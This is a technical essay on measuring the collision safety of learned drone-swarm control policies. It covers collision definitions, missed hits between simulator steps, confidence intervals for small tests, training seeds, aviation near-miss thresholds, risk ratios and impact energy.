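The barrier certificates had the lowest collision rate, but drones using them flew about a third further than drones using the learned policy. The order changed in a much tighter room, where the learned policy had the higher success rate. That room had 32 drones and columns 0.8 metres wide in 80 percent of the squares, which left gaps of only 20 centimetres between neighbouring columns.

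Huang and colleagues also tested the policy in two scenarios that were not part of its training. The success rate was 0.83 when all eight drones chased a moving goal and 0.85 when they swapped goals at a random moment. The paper gives no collision rates for these tests, and they can't be inferred from the success rates because a drone can miss its goal without colliding. In simulation, a smaller network that the researchers trained for real drones had a success rate of 0.88 and a collision rate of 0.04, so the remaining 8 percent of its drones missed their goals without hitting anything. In the main comparison, the success and collision rates add up to one in every row, so every failure there was a collision.

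### What registers as a collision

Simulators detect collisions by contact or by distance. The *Collision Configuration Guide* for PyBulletFleet, a robot fleet simulator, describes both methods. With full physics, the simulator checks for contact between the modelled bodies. Without full physics, it measures the closest distance between two objects and registers a collision if that distance is within a margin. The guide suggests a margin of 0.02 (2 centimetres, if the unit is metres).

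A common shortcut is to treat each drone as a disc or a ball. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) gives the drone and the intruder each a radius of 15 centimetres, so they touch when their centres are 30 centimetres apart.

Huang and colleagues don't state their collision distance, so readers have to estimate it from the code of the earlier Batra study. A sample training command in *quad-swarm-rl*, a copy of that code, sets the collision radius to 2.0 and starts the proximity penalty at a radius of 4.0, without giving units. Batra and colleagues' paper gives a distance of twice the width of the drone's frame. If the 4.0 is that distance, the unit is half a frame width, and the simulator registers a collision when two drones' centres are one frame width apart, roughly when the frames touch.

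In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) count near mid-air collisions, which they define as two aircraft coming within 100 metres of each other. They simulate 20 delivery drones from two companies on crossing routes over a suburb of Dallas, with policies that can only change speed. They sometimes call these events collisions, but 100 metres is more than a thousand times the width of the small quadrotors in the Huang study, so the two studies' results can't be compared as collision rates.

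The definition should also cover these points:

- **Which objects count.** *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* counts hits on obstacles, the ground and the edge of the test area. Huang and colleagues combine drones and obstacles. Chiu and colleagues report them separately, and in their harder test 10 percent of drones hit another drone and 8 percent hit an obstacle. For a claim about how drones behave towards each other, only the first figure matters.
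- **Which part of the flight counts.** *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) trains a drone swarm under three rules. The first allows collisions, the second forbids them only in the final positions, and the third forbids them along the whole path. The paper reports "zero collisions" under the second rule, which leaves open whether the drones passed through each other on the way.
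- **Whether the count is a total or a difference.** In the *Interruption-Aware* study, something temporarily overrides the policy and then hands back control. One of its measures counts only the cases in which the interrupted flight has a collision and an otherwise matching flight without the interruption does not. A zero there means that interruptions caused no additional collisions. The paper reports the total collision rate separately.

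### Fast drones between two checks

A simulator that checks for collisions at fixed intervals can miss one that begins and ends between two checks. In pursuit tests, the simulated drones of Batra and colleagues exceeded 7 metres per second. At that speed and a hundred commands per second, a drone travels 7 centimetres between commands, and two drones flying head-on get 14 centimetres closer. In *Dashing for the Golden Snitch* (2024), two real quadrotors flew at up to 13.65 metres per second. At the same command rate, a drone flying that fast would travel almost 14 centimetres between commands, and two flying head-on would get about 27 centimetres closer.

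Suppose that the program registers a collision when two centres are closer than $D$. If the drones pass each other at a relative speed $v$, and their closest approach is $m$, they stay within that distance for

$$t = \frac{2\sqrt{D^2 - m^2}}{v}$$

If two drones are within the collision distance for a time $t$ shorter than the interval $\Delta t$ between checks, the program detects the collision with probability $t/\Delta t$. A Crazyflie is 9.2 centimetres wide. With that width as the collision distance and one check every hundredth of a second, a dead-centre hit at a closing speed of 14 metres per second lasts 13 milliseconds, so the program always detects it. A glancing hit in which the centres pass 8 centimetres apart lasts 6.5 milliseconds, and the program misses about one in three. At 27 metres per second, it also misses about a third of dead-centre hits.

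The simulator of Batra and colleagues calculates the drones' motion 200 times per second. If it also checks for contact that often, it catches all the hits in this example. The delivery simulation of Sharifi and colleagues uses three-second steps. An aircraft at the top speed of 44.88 metres per second covers 135 metres in one step, more than the 100 metres that define the event. If the program checks separation once per step, it would miss about 9 percent of cases in which two such aircraft on routes at right angles pass 50 metres apart. At the average speed of around 24 metres per second, it could miss only passes wider than about 86 metres.

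The remedy is cheap. Instead of testing the positions at each step, the program can calculate the closest approach within the step:

$$d_{\min} = \min_{0 \le s \le \Delta t} \lVert \mathbf{p} + s\,\mathbf{v} \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the position of one drone relative to the other at the start of the step and $\mathbf{v}$ their relative velocity. This assumes straight flight during the step, which is reasonable over a hundredth of a second but less so over three seconds.

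### Repeated hits, chains and removed aircraft

Huang and colleagues base their collision rate on the number of drones with at least one collision, so a drone that bounces off a column and then hits two neighbours counts once. Batra and colleagues measure collisions per minute, so the same drone adds to the count at each new contact. The first measure is closer to the number of drones an operator would lose, and the second is closer to the number of impacts.

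When two drones hit each other, a program may record one event or one for each drone. Sharifi and colleagues remove both aircraft after an event, so readers can check how they count. In their main result, where each company has its own learned policy and the two companies fly different aircraft, they report 0.22 events per episode and 19.55 successful aircraft out of 20. The 0.45 aircraft lost are about twice the number of events, so one event is one pair. But when both companies fly identical aircraft, the same table lists 0.30 events and only 0.21 aircraft lost, which is hard to reconcile with removing two aircraft each time. Comparing events with losses is quick and worth doing for any paper that reports both.

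Collisions can also cause further collisions. In the simulator of Chiu and colleagues, two drones that hit each other bounce apart and spin at five to ten turns per second, and a tumbling drone may well hit a third. Batra and colleagues attribute much of the high count in their largest group to such chains. The first collision in a chain results from the policy, but the later ones depend heavily on the simulator's rough model of an impact, so it helps to know the number of first collisions as well as the total.

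Ending the episode at the first collision, as Hong and colleagues do with their single drone, prevents chains of collisions but also shortens the flight. A rate per minute must then use the minutes flown, not the planned length of the episodes. Removing only the aircraft involved creates a different distortion, because it reduces traffic for the remaining aircraft. In Sharifi and colleagues' study, a policy that changes speed at random produced 7.99 events per episode, nearly all at two points where routes merge, and only 0.10 at the intersection beyond them. Conventional rules produced 0.77 at the same intersection, almost eight times as many. Most of the random policy's aircraft had been removed before they reached the intersection, so its lower count there does not show that random flying is safer.

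If a collision neither ends the episode nor rules out success, a policy may collide almost any number of times without lowering its success rate. In Hao's robot-arm simulation, the pillars have no solid body, so the arm can pass through one and still reach its goal. Hao notes that the raw success rate stays near 100 percent even when a policy collides in 80 percent of episodes.

Hao therefore sorts episodes into four outcomes, according to whether the arm reached the goal or ran out of time and whether it collided. With the widest pillars, the policies trained without a proximity penalty had a safe success rate of 9.5 percent and collided in 90.4 percent of episodes. Few of these collisions stopped the arm from reaching the goal, so the raw success rate was about 99 percent. The same four outcomes would suit drones and take up no more room in a table than a success rate and a collision rate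 with unclear definitions.

### From drones to episodes to flight hours

The collision rate of 0.03 in the Huang study is per drone per episode. Someone responsible for the whole group may want to know how many episodes contain a collision, which depends on how much the collisions cluster in the same episodes.

With eight drones, an average of $8 \times 0.03 = 0.24$ drones per episode have a collision. If every affected episode has just one such drone, which has hit a column, then 24 percent of episodes contain a collision. If all eight drones always collide in the same episodes, only 3 percent do. In general, for a rate $q$ per drone and $N$ drones,

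$$q \;\le\; P(\text{at least one collision in the episode}) \;\le\; \min(1,\, Nq)$$

If each of $N = 8$ drones independently has a $q = 3$ percent chance of colliding in an episode, the probability that at least one collides is $1-(1-q)^N = 1 - 0.97^8 \approx 22$ percent. If all the collisions are between drones, each affected episode has at least two colliding drones, so the upper limit on this probability halves from 24 to 12 percent. The paper counts collisions with drones and obstacles together, which doesn't allow a closer estimate.

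Converting to flight hours requires the episode length, which Huang and colleagues give as 1,500 steps. At 100 steps per second, the rate Batra and colleagues used, an episode lasts 15 seconds. The sample command in *quad-swarm-rl* also sets 15 seconds, although Batra and colleagues used 16-second episodes. One drone flight hour (one drone flying for one hour) then contains 240 episodes, and $240 \times 0.03 = 7.2$ of them include a collision for that drone.

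| Unit | The same result | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Per drone and episode | 3% | nothing further |
| Per episode with eight drones | 3% to 24% | 22% if drones fail independently |
| Per drone flight hour | 7.2 episodes with a collision | 15-second episodes |
| Per hour of the whole group | 58 drone-episodes with a collision | eight drones in the air throughout |
| Per kilometre flown | 5.7 drone-episodes with a collision | the average distance of 5.3 metres |

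The hourly figure represents 240 separate episodes, so it is not a forecast for a continuous hour-long flight. Every episode begins with drones thrown into the air at random angles among columns, and some end with eight drones crowding around one goal. These conditions are much harder than cruising. The figure also counts each drone at most once per episode, so it can understate the number of impacts.

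The choice of unit can affect a comparison. The learned policy had three times as many colliding drones per flight as the barrier certificates, but four times as many per kilometre, because its paths were shorter. A delivery company would probably prefer the rate per flight, since its customers order deliveries and a longer route to the same address shouldn't improve the safety figure.

Converting units also doesn't make different events comparable. In the main result of Sharifi and colleagues, 20 aircraft fly for about eight minutes each, or 2.7 flight hours per episode, so 0.22 events per episode is about one event per 12 flight hours. This is roughly one-ninetieth of the hourly rate from the Huang study, but Sharifi and colleagues counted passes within 100 metres on delivery routes, while the Huang study counted contacts in a crowded room.

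### What a small test can show

A test with no collisions doesn't show that the collision rate is zero. If the true probability of a collision is $p$ in each flight, and the flights are independent, then the probability of $n$ flights without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean test leaves plausible is the one at which such a result would still happen 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

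For 20 episodes this gives 13.9 percent. So a policy that collides in one episode out of seven has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 test episodes without a collision.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. For small $p$, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, so the upper limit is about $3/n$. The rule gives 15 percent for 20 episodes, which is a little too high, and 1 percent for 300, which is almost exact.

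When there are some collisions, the exact interval (also called the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives a lower and an upper limit. For $k$ collisions in $n$ flights, the 95 percent interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

and $X$ is the number of collisions that a new test of the same size would produce. Over many repeated tests, intervals constructed like this contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

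One collision in five flights is a rate of 20 percent, but its interval runs from 0.5 to 72 percent. The test shows that the policy can crash and hardly anything else. (For zero collisions in 20 episodes, this two-sided method has an upper limit of 16.8 percent instead of 13.9, because it reserves half of the 5 percent for the lower end. Papers should say which version they use.)

Published differences often amount to one or two flights. Su and Aouf's two systems collided in one and two episodes out of 20, which gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.1 to 25 percent and 1 to 32 percent for their collision rates. All the success rates in the tables of *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning* are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test flights for each. Among 100 obstacles, its main version succeeded in 96.9 percent of flights and a version with added memory in 97.7 percent, a difference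 of one flight. The main version's 3.1 percent failure rate has an interval of 0.9 to 7.8 percent.

The rate that Batra and colleagues give for their eight-drone group, 0.02 collisions per minute per drone, is an average over 20 episodes. If the test episodes lasted 16 seconds, like those in training, the drones flew for about 43 drone-minutes altogether, and 0.02 is the rate that a single recorded collision would produce. After further training the rate was 0.00. Zero collisions in 43 drone-minutes is still compatible with about four per drone flight hour, so this pair of numbers is no evidence that the extra training helped. (The improvement in the larger groups involves far more collisions.)

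Huang and colleagues don't say how many episodes their main comparison used. If it was 20, as in the unseen scenarios, there were 160 drone flights. Collision rates of 0.03 and 0.01 would then mean that about five and two drones collided, with intervals of 1.0 to 7.1 percent and 0.2 to 4.4 percent even if every drone counts as independent. Both methods would clearly differ from GLAS, but not from each other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 3 and 1 percent, a researcher would need about 765 independent drone flights with each method, or 96 episodes with eight drones. In practice, more episodes would be needed because drones in the same episode aren't independent.

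### Why eight drones are not eight tests

Drones in the same episode face the same obstacles and often share a goal, and a collision between two of them is a failure for both. Several drones therefore tend to fail in a difficult episode. The intervals above treat each failure as independent evidence, so they are too narrow when researchers use the number of drones, rather than the number of episodes, as the sample size.

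Chiu and colleagues published enough detail to measure the effect. They ran 50 trials with eight simulated drones and reported both the share of drones that succeeded and the share of trials in which all eight succeeded.

| Test | Drones that succeeded | Trials in which all eight succeeded | Expected if drones were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line flight | 97.5% | 88% | 82% |
| Swapping goals | 84.3% | 48% | 26% |

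In the goal-swapping test, complete successes were almost twice as common as independence predicts. Failures were therefore concentrated in fewer trials.

The spread of the results can be used to correct the sample size. In the same test, an average of 10 percent of the drones in a trial hit another drone, with a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points from trial to trial. For eight independent drones, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 8}$, or 10.6 points. The observed variance is therefore three times what it would be under independence, a ratio called the design effect. The 400 drone flights thus carry about as much information on drone-to-drone collisions as 133 independent ones. Part of the excess variance is unavoidable because every such collision involves two drones, and this pairing alone doubles the variance. For collisions with obstacles, the design effect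 is only about 1.3.

With a design effect of three, the comparison between 3 and 1 percent would need nearly 300 episodes per method instead of 96. A simpler solution is to use the episode as the unit of analysis and count the episodes with at least one collision. Researchers who want a rate per drone can calculate the interval by resampling whole episodes, which keeps drones from the same episode together.

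This matters most when there were no collisions. Twenty collision-free episodes with eight drones are 160 collision-free drone flights, and the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.9 percent per drone. But without any collisions, we cannot measure how strongly they cluster. If one bad situation would bring down all eight drones, the test contained only 20 independent chances to find it. However strongly collisions cluster, the upper limit is about 14 percent per episode.

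A shared layout has a similar effect in tests of a single drone. Hong and colleagues tested their policy in eight repetitions of 500 flights at every setting, with a new obstacle layout for each repetition. In their three hardest environments, the standard deviation of the success rate between repetitions was 4 to 7 percentage points. If the layout made no difference, it would be only 1.8 points for 500 flights with a success rate of around 80 percent. By this measure, the 4,000 flights give about as much information as 260 to 800 independent ones. That is still far better than 20 episodes. The variation is visible only because the researchers repeated the test with new layouts. Spreading the same number of flights over more layouts would have given a more precise average.

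### Training seeds

The policy network starts with random weights, and training adds random starting states, noise and commands. A number called the seed determines these random values. Training runs with the same reward and code but different seeds produce different policies, which may collide at considerably different rates.

Hao trained 30 policies for each main version of the reward and tested each policy on 50 goals. Of the 30 trained without a proximity penalty, 21 stopped colliding with pillars of the size used in training before training ended, and nine did not. A single training run could therefore have given either result. Batra et al. and Huang et al. each used four seeds, and Sharifi et al. used five.

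More test flights can't make up for too few training seeds. Ten thousand flights with one policy would measure that policy's collision rate precisely, but we would still know almost nothing about the next policy the same method produces. Hong and colleagues vary the layout between repetitions but not the training run, so their results describe one policy. When a claim is about a training method, each seed counts as roughly one observation, and the uncertainty interval should reflect the differences between seeds. Hao calculates intervals this way and checks the main comparisons with a rank-based test, because rates near 0 or 100 percent don't follow a bell curve.

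An operator's drones will all carry one particular policy, and an average over several seeds doesn't describe it. The operator would naturally choose the trained policy that tests best, but the result of that test tends to understate the policy's collision rate. Suppose that four policies each have a true collision rate of 5 percent per flight and each make 20 test flights. Any one of them has a 36 percent chance of no collisions, and there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the four has none. An operator who chose that policy and reported its test result would claim zero collisions for a policy with a 5 percent collision rate. The chosen policy needs a second test on new flights, and only the second result should go into the safety claim.

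### How many flight hours a low rate requires

For long operations, it is easier to work with a rate $\lambda$ per flight hour. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the length of collision-free flying needed to support a claimed rate with 95 percent confidence:

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

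Showing with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below one in 100,000 drone flight hours takes about 300,000 hours without a collision. One drone would have to fly day and night for 34 years. A hundred drones could do it in about four months, if they met enough different situations to count as separate evidence and nobody changed the policy in the meantime, since hours flown before retraining are evidence about the old policy.

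A good fleet can also easily fail a test that allows no collisions. If its true rate is one collision per million hours, a tenth of the claimed rate, it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one collision in 300,000 hours. Allowing a few collisions makes a good fleet less likely to fail, but the test has to run longer.

| Collisions allowed | Flight hours needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Chance that a fleet with a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000 passes |
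|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 97% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 99% |

The testers have to choose the row before they begin. If they plan for zero collisions, record one and then extend the test until the next row fits, they give themselves several chances to pass, and the confidence is no longer 95 percent.

Simulation makes it practical to collect this many flight hours. Batra and colleagues trained four policies at once on one server with four graphics cards, simulating about 11,000 hours of drone flight in under 19 hours. At that speed, 300,000 hours would take about three weeks. They would support a rate of one collision in 100,000 hours for the simulated drones, under the simulator's own traffic, sensor noise and definition of a collision. If the program checks for contact too rarely to catch a glancing hit at full speed, it will miss such hits just as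 often in another 300,000 hours.

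## Choosing safety measures that do not depend on the reward

Longer tests give more precise estimates, but they don't correct a poor choice of safety measure, such as the return. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* includes average return, the mean total reward per test flight, in its evaluation. It describes this measure as covering both efficiency and "compliance with safety constraints", and presents its method's higher returns as evidence of robustness. The paper also defines a collision rate, but its results tables give only success rates.

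### What an average return mixes together

At each step, the reward in that study adds the drone's speed towards the goal, in metres per second, to the average logarithm of the distances measured by its 144 laser beams. Smaller terms penalise abrupt changes in velocity and flying too high or too low. Reaching the goal adds 100 points, a collision subtracts 50, and leaving the permitted space subtracts 20.

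Suppose the goal is 20 metres away, the simulator runs 50 steps per second, and obstacles are so sparse that nearly every beam reads its maximum of 4 metres. Without the smaller terms, three possible flights score as follows.

| Flight | Speed term | Distance term | Final event | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s, reaches the goal | 1,000 | 347 | +100 | 1,447 |
| 2 m/s, reaches the goal | 1,000 | 693 | +100 | 1,793 |
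| 2 m/s, crashes halfway | 500 | 347 | −50 | 797 |

A policy that flies at 2 metres per second could crash halfway through about 35 percent of its flights and still match the average return of a policy that flies at 4 metres per second and never crashes. With 20 steps per second, the figure is 28 percent. The distance term adds points at every step, so the slower policy's longer flights collect more points, which offset its crashes.

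Near misses hardly affect the total reward. If a drone skims a thin trunk and four beams read 20 centimetres, the distance term drops from 1.39 to 1.30 for those few steps. Nobody can work out the number of crashes or close passes from the average reward, because it combines speed, flight time and clearance.

### What makes a measure independent

An independent safety measure has its own definition of danger, thresholds and code, and nobody has used it to train or select the policy.

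The definition of a safety measure should start from what could destroy an aircraft or hurt someone, not from what was convenient to penalise. The thresholds matter because a policy learns where its penalties begin. If the proximity penalty starts at two frame widths and the evaluation also counts passes within two frame widths, the evaluation mostly checks whether the policy learned to avoid the penalty.

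Separate code for the safety measure protects against mistakes shared with the reward. If a simulator misses glancing hits, the penalty and the collision count will both leave them out. A second program, preferably written by someone else, should calculate the measure from the drones' recorded true positions, not from the noisy positions the policy received.

The safety measure must not be used in the reward, or to decide when to stop training, how to adjust the reward weights, which seed to choose, or when to move the policy to a harder stage. Su and Aouf used their collision rate for the last of these decisions.

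The usual collision rate fails at least one of these tests because the same contact signal in the simulator typically triggers the penalty and adds to the count. It still belongs in the results because collisions matter in themselves, but it needs to be reported with other measures.

A safety measure can also be more independent of the reward for some policies than for others in the same study. In Hao's robot-arm tests, the proximity penalty acts directly on clearance. A large clearance therefore confirms that the reward had its intended effect on policies trained with the penalty, while clearance is a new measure for the other policies. The test with wider pillars is more independent for both groups because no policy trained with them.

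### Minimum separation and time to closest approach

The simplest alternative to counting contacts is to record how close the drones came. For drones $i$ and $j$, the minimum separation over a flight is

$$m_{ij} = \min_t \lVert \mathbf{p}_i(t) - \mathbf{p}_j(t) \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i(t)$ is the position of drone $i$ at time $t$. The smallest $m_{ij}$ over all pairs gives one number per flight, and the distribution of these numbers over many flights shows how often the group came within any given distance.

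The low end of the clearance distribution matters most, and an average can hide it. Without a proximity penalty, Hao's mean clearance was 9.6 millimetres, more than the 5 millimetres later added to each side of the pillars. Safe success still fell from 92.5 to 69.3 percent with the wider pillars, because many attempts had much less clearance than the mean. Researchers should report the 1st and 5th percentiles of clearance as well as the median.

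Minimum separation doesn't show how fast the drones were moving or whether they were approaching each other. It also tends to shrink as flights get longer or groups get larger, because there are more chances for a close pass. Eight drones form 28 pairs, and 128 drones form 8,128. Horizontal and vertical distances need to be recorded separately, because the air one drone pushes down can make another drone below it lose control without contact.

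Time to closest approach adds motion. If $\mathbf{p}$ is a neighbour's relative position and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity, and both drones keep flying straight, then

$$t_{\text{CPA}} = \max\!\left(0,\, -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{CPA}} = \lVert \mathbf{p} + t_{\text{CPA}}\,\mathbf{v} \rVert$$

A neighbour 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, closing at 10 metres per second, will pass 1 metre away in two seconds. Both numbers are needed to judge the danger, because an encounter is dangerous only if the predicted miss distance is small and there is little time to turn.

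The time threshold can be based on how quickly the aircraft can stop instead of on the reward. Batra and colleagues' real drones could stop from 4 metres per second in about 0.6 seconds, so a warning threshold of one second would leave them a small margin.

The weakness of this measure is that it assumes straight flight. Two drones hovering 30 centimetres apart have no relative velocity, so their time to closest approach is undefined, although a gust could push them together. Agile drones that routinely turn away at the last moment will also produce many alarms. Whether those alarms are false depends on how reliably the drones turn.

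### Well clear and near mid-air collision

Aviation has long used fixed distances around an aircraft to measure danger. An aircraft loses *well clear* when another comes so close that the first should already have acted to stay away. A *near mid-air collision*, or NMAC, is a much closer pass. Researchers count these events because real collisions are too rare to count and because a simulator can detect these events without knowing the shape of either aircraft.

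The distances depend on which aircraft meet. An event occurs when all the values in a cell hold at the same moment.

| Encounter | Loss of well clear | Near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Larger uncrewed aircraft and other aircraft | Predicted miss within 4,000 ft (1,219 m), within 35 seconds, and 450 ft (137 m) vertically | 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically |
| Small drone and crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft (610 m) horizontally and 250 ft (76 m) vertically | The same |
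| Two small drones (proposals) | 113 to 167 ft (34 to 51 m) horizontally and 34 to 50 ft (10 to 15 m) vertically | 50 ft (15 m) horizontally and 15 ft (4.6 m) vertically |

The 35 seconds in the first row refer to a quantity called modified tau. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) describes it as roughly the time needed to cover the remaining distance when the aircraft are far apart. The usual formula is

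$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,s} \qquad \text{for } r > D$$

where $r$ is the horizontal distance, $s$ the speed at which it is shrinking, and $D$ is 4,000 feet. Once $r$ falls below $D$, the time counts as zero. This ensures that an aircraft drifting slowly towards another still loses well clear, which a simple time to closest approach would miss.

The crewed NMAC distances are partly a historical accident. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), they rest on pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses in 1968. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues report in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the 1968 study used a single distance of 500 feet in any direction. They trace the present cylinder to a 1983 safety study of TCAS, airliners' collision avoidance system, and say its dimensions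 mainly reflected the size of those airliners.

For drones, Weinert and colleagues started from the largest aircraft they wanted to cover, which has a wingspan of 25 feet. Two fit side by side within 50 feet. They then checked that, if neither drone tried to avoid the other, no more than about one in ten passes inside the smaller cylinder would be an actual collision. This matches a long-standing assumption for crewed aircraft. They also proposed two slightly larger cylinders in case big drones become more common.

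The choice of cylinder greatly affects the count. In roughly 300,000 simulated encounters between drones, Weinert and colleagues found a near mid-air collision in 76.8 percent by the crewed-aircraft definition and in 9.1 percent by the smaller one. Passes through the smaller cylinder are also easier to miss, because the simulator recorded positions once per second and two drones meeting head-on at the highest simulated speed cross it in about a third of a second.

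The proposed well-clear distances between drones have a different basis. In *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues studied drones that avoid each other using the identity and position signals that most drones in the United States must broadcast. They based their minimum distances on the errors of two grades of satellite positioning, doubled because both drones' positions are uncertain. These minimums reflect what the equipment can support and are not necessarily safe.

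Standards for encounters between drones are still incomplete. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) mainly covers small drones meeting crewed aircraft. It defines a near-collision measure for two drones but leaves the required performance to future work. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, a university research project, notes that the proposed distances for drones near crewed aircraft are often based on simulations in which no aircraft takes avoiding action. The project is also examining smaller distances for encounters between drones.

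None of these distances suits the indoor experiments described so far. In a room ten metres square, no two drones can be more than 14.1 metres apart horizontally, so any pair within 4.6 metres of each other in height would always count as a near mid-air collision. Weinert and colleagues exclude formation flight for a similar reason, but say that drones behaving distinctly from each other should not count as a formation.

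Indoor researchers can keep the reasoning and change the size. If drones that don't avoid each other pass at random, the chance of a pass within distance $R$ grows with the area $\pi R^2$. One in ten of these passes is a contact when

$$\left(\frac{D_c}{R}\right)^2 = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \approx 3.2\,D_c$$

where $D_c$ is the centre-to-centre distance at which the drones touch. For a Crazyflie, 9.2 centimetres wide, $R$ is about 29 centimetres. In the Batra set-up, this threshold would lie well outside the two frame widths at which the proximity penalty begins, and it comes from a separate argument.

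The one-in-ten relationship holds only without avoidance. A policy that reliably passes other drones at 25 centimetres has many near collisions but no contacts, while one that keeps well away but occasionally fails completely has few near collisions, most of which may be contacts. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) converts near-collision risk into collision risk by multiplying it by the probability of contact for aircraft that don't manoeuvre. This works only if avoidance leaves the spread of distances inside the cylinder roughly unchanged, which is doubtful for a policy trained to treat contact as a special case.

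### A risk ratio, including the collisions that avoidance causes

The number of near collisions depends heavily on the traffic. The risk ratio partly corrects for this by comparing the same encounters with and without avoidance:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means the system leaves a tenth of the original risk, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that TCAS reduces collision risk about eightfold when one aircraft carries it, and 62-fold when both carry it and their pilots follow its advice. These reductions correspond to ratios of 0.125 and 0.016.

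Avoidance maneuvers can also create danger. Bagnall and colleagues saw their system turn harmless encounters into near collisions, and they counted these against the system. In a common case, the drone was too low to descend, so it climbed into the other drone's path.

Suppose that a test contains 10,000 encounters, of which 1,000 would end in a near mid-air collision without avoidance.

| | Near collision with the system | No near collision with the system |
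|---|---|---|
| Near collision without it (1,000) | 60 | 940 |
| No near collision without it (9,000) | 40 | 8,960 |

The system fails to resolve 60 near collisions and causes another 40, so the risk ratio is $(60+40)/1{,}000 = 0.10$. A test that included only the 1,000 dangerous encounters would have missed the 40 that the system caused and given a ratio of 0.06.

The result also depends on the proportion of dangerous encounters, $q$:

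$$R = u + i\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Here $u$ is the share of dangerous encounters that the system fails to resolve (0.06), and $i$ is the share of harmless ones that it turns into near collisions (40 in 9,000, or 0.0044). If one encounter in a hundred is dangerous instead of one in ten, the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Below about one in 210, the system causes more near collisions than it prevents. The increase would usually be less steep in practice, because the additional harmless encounters tend to be more distant and less likely to become near collisions. Even so, the same software can pass or fail depending on the test set. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) cites an international limit of 0.18 against aircraft without a collision avoidance system. The system in this example would meet that limit on the first test set and exceed it on the second.

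This probably affected the drone study by Bagnall and colleagues. With a detection range of 656 feet, the near-collision risk ratio was 0.044 when the system tried to keep 100 feet of horizontal separation and 0.251 when it tried to keep 200 feet. A system trying to keep more separation may well run out of room to maneuver. But the researchers also spread the encounters over a volume that grew with the desired separation. If the miss distances were evenly distributed and the intruder flew straight, about one encounter in nine would have been dangerous in the first set and one in 36 in the second. Comparing the two ratios therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the larger separation.

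"Without the system" also needs a definition when a policy handles the whole flight, because there is no separate avoidance function to switch off. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) uses a null policy in which the drone makes no avoidance manoeuvre, and compares all its alternatives on the same set of encounters. The equivalent for a group is to have every drone fly straight to its goal at normal speed. If eight drones are swapping places across a circle, this baseline sends them all through the centre at once, so almost any policy will have an excellent ratio. Researchers should publish the two counts as well as the ratio.

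Assumed risk ratios need the same care. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of learned traffic management for air taxis, estimates collisions using an assumed risk ratio of 0.005 for the onboard last-minute avoidance system, which it does not simulate. The near mid-air collisions counted in the simulation are therefore better evidence about the learned traffic management than the estimated collisions.

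### How severe a collision or close pass is

A collision between two drones jostling over a landing spot is less serious than one at full speed. Closing speed, the rate at which the distance between the drones shrinks just before contact, captures much of the difference. The energy available to do damage is at most

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v_{\text{rel}}^2$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed. Two of the 220-gram racing drones of Geles and colleagues meeting head-on, each at 22 metres per second, would have 106 joules available. At a relative speed of 1 metre per second, they would have 0.06.

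The invented results below show why these measures should be reported alongside the collision rate. Two policies each control 1,000 flights with 1-kilogram drones that touch when their centres are 40 centimetres apart.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a collision | 1% | 1% |
| Median closest approach between centres | 3.0 m | 0.7 m |
| Flights with a pass within 1.3 m | 4% | 85% |
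| Typical relative speed at contact | 1 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Energy at that speed | 0.25 J | 36 J |

Policy B's collisions have 144 times the energy of policy A's, and its ordinary flights leave little room for error. If position errors in real flight reduced the closest approach by 30 centimetres, half of B's flights would end in contact. A's collision rate would probably change much less, but checking this would require the lowest percentiles of its closest-approach distance.

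Impact energy does not show which parts touched, and even a light contact with a propeller can bring a drone down. A 1-kilogram drone falling from 30 metres gains 294 joules, far more than the impact energy of either collision. For people below, the drone's height and mass may therefore matter more than the speed of the collision.

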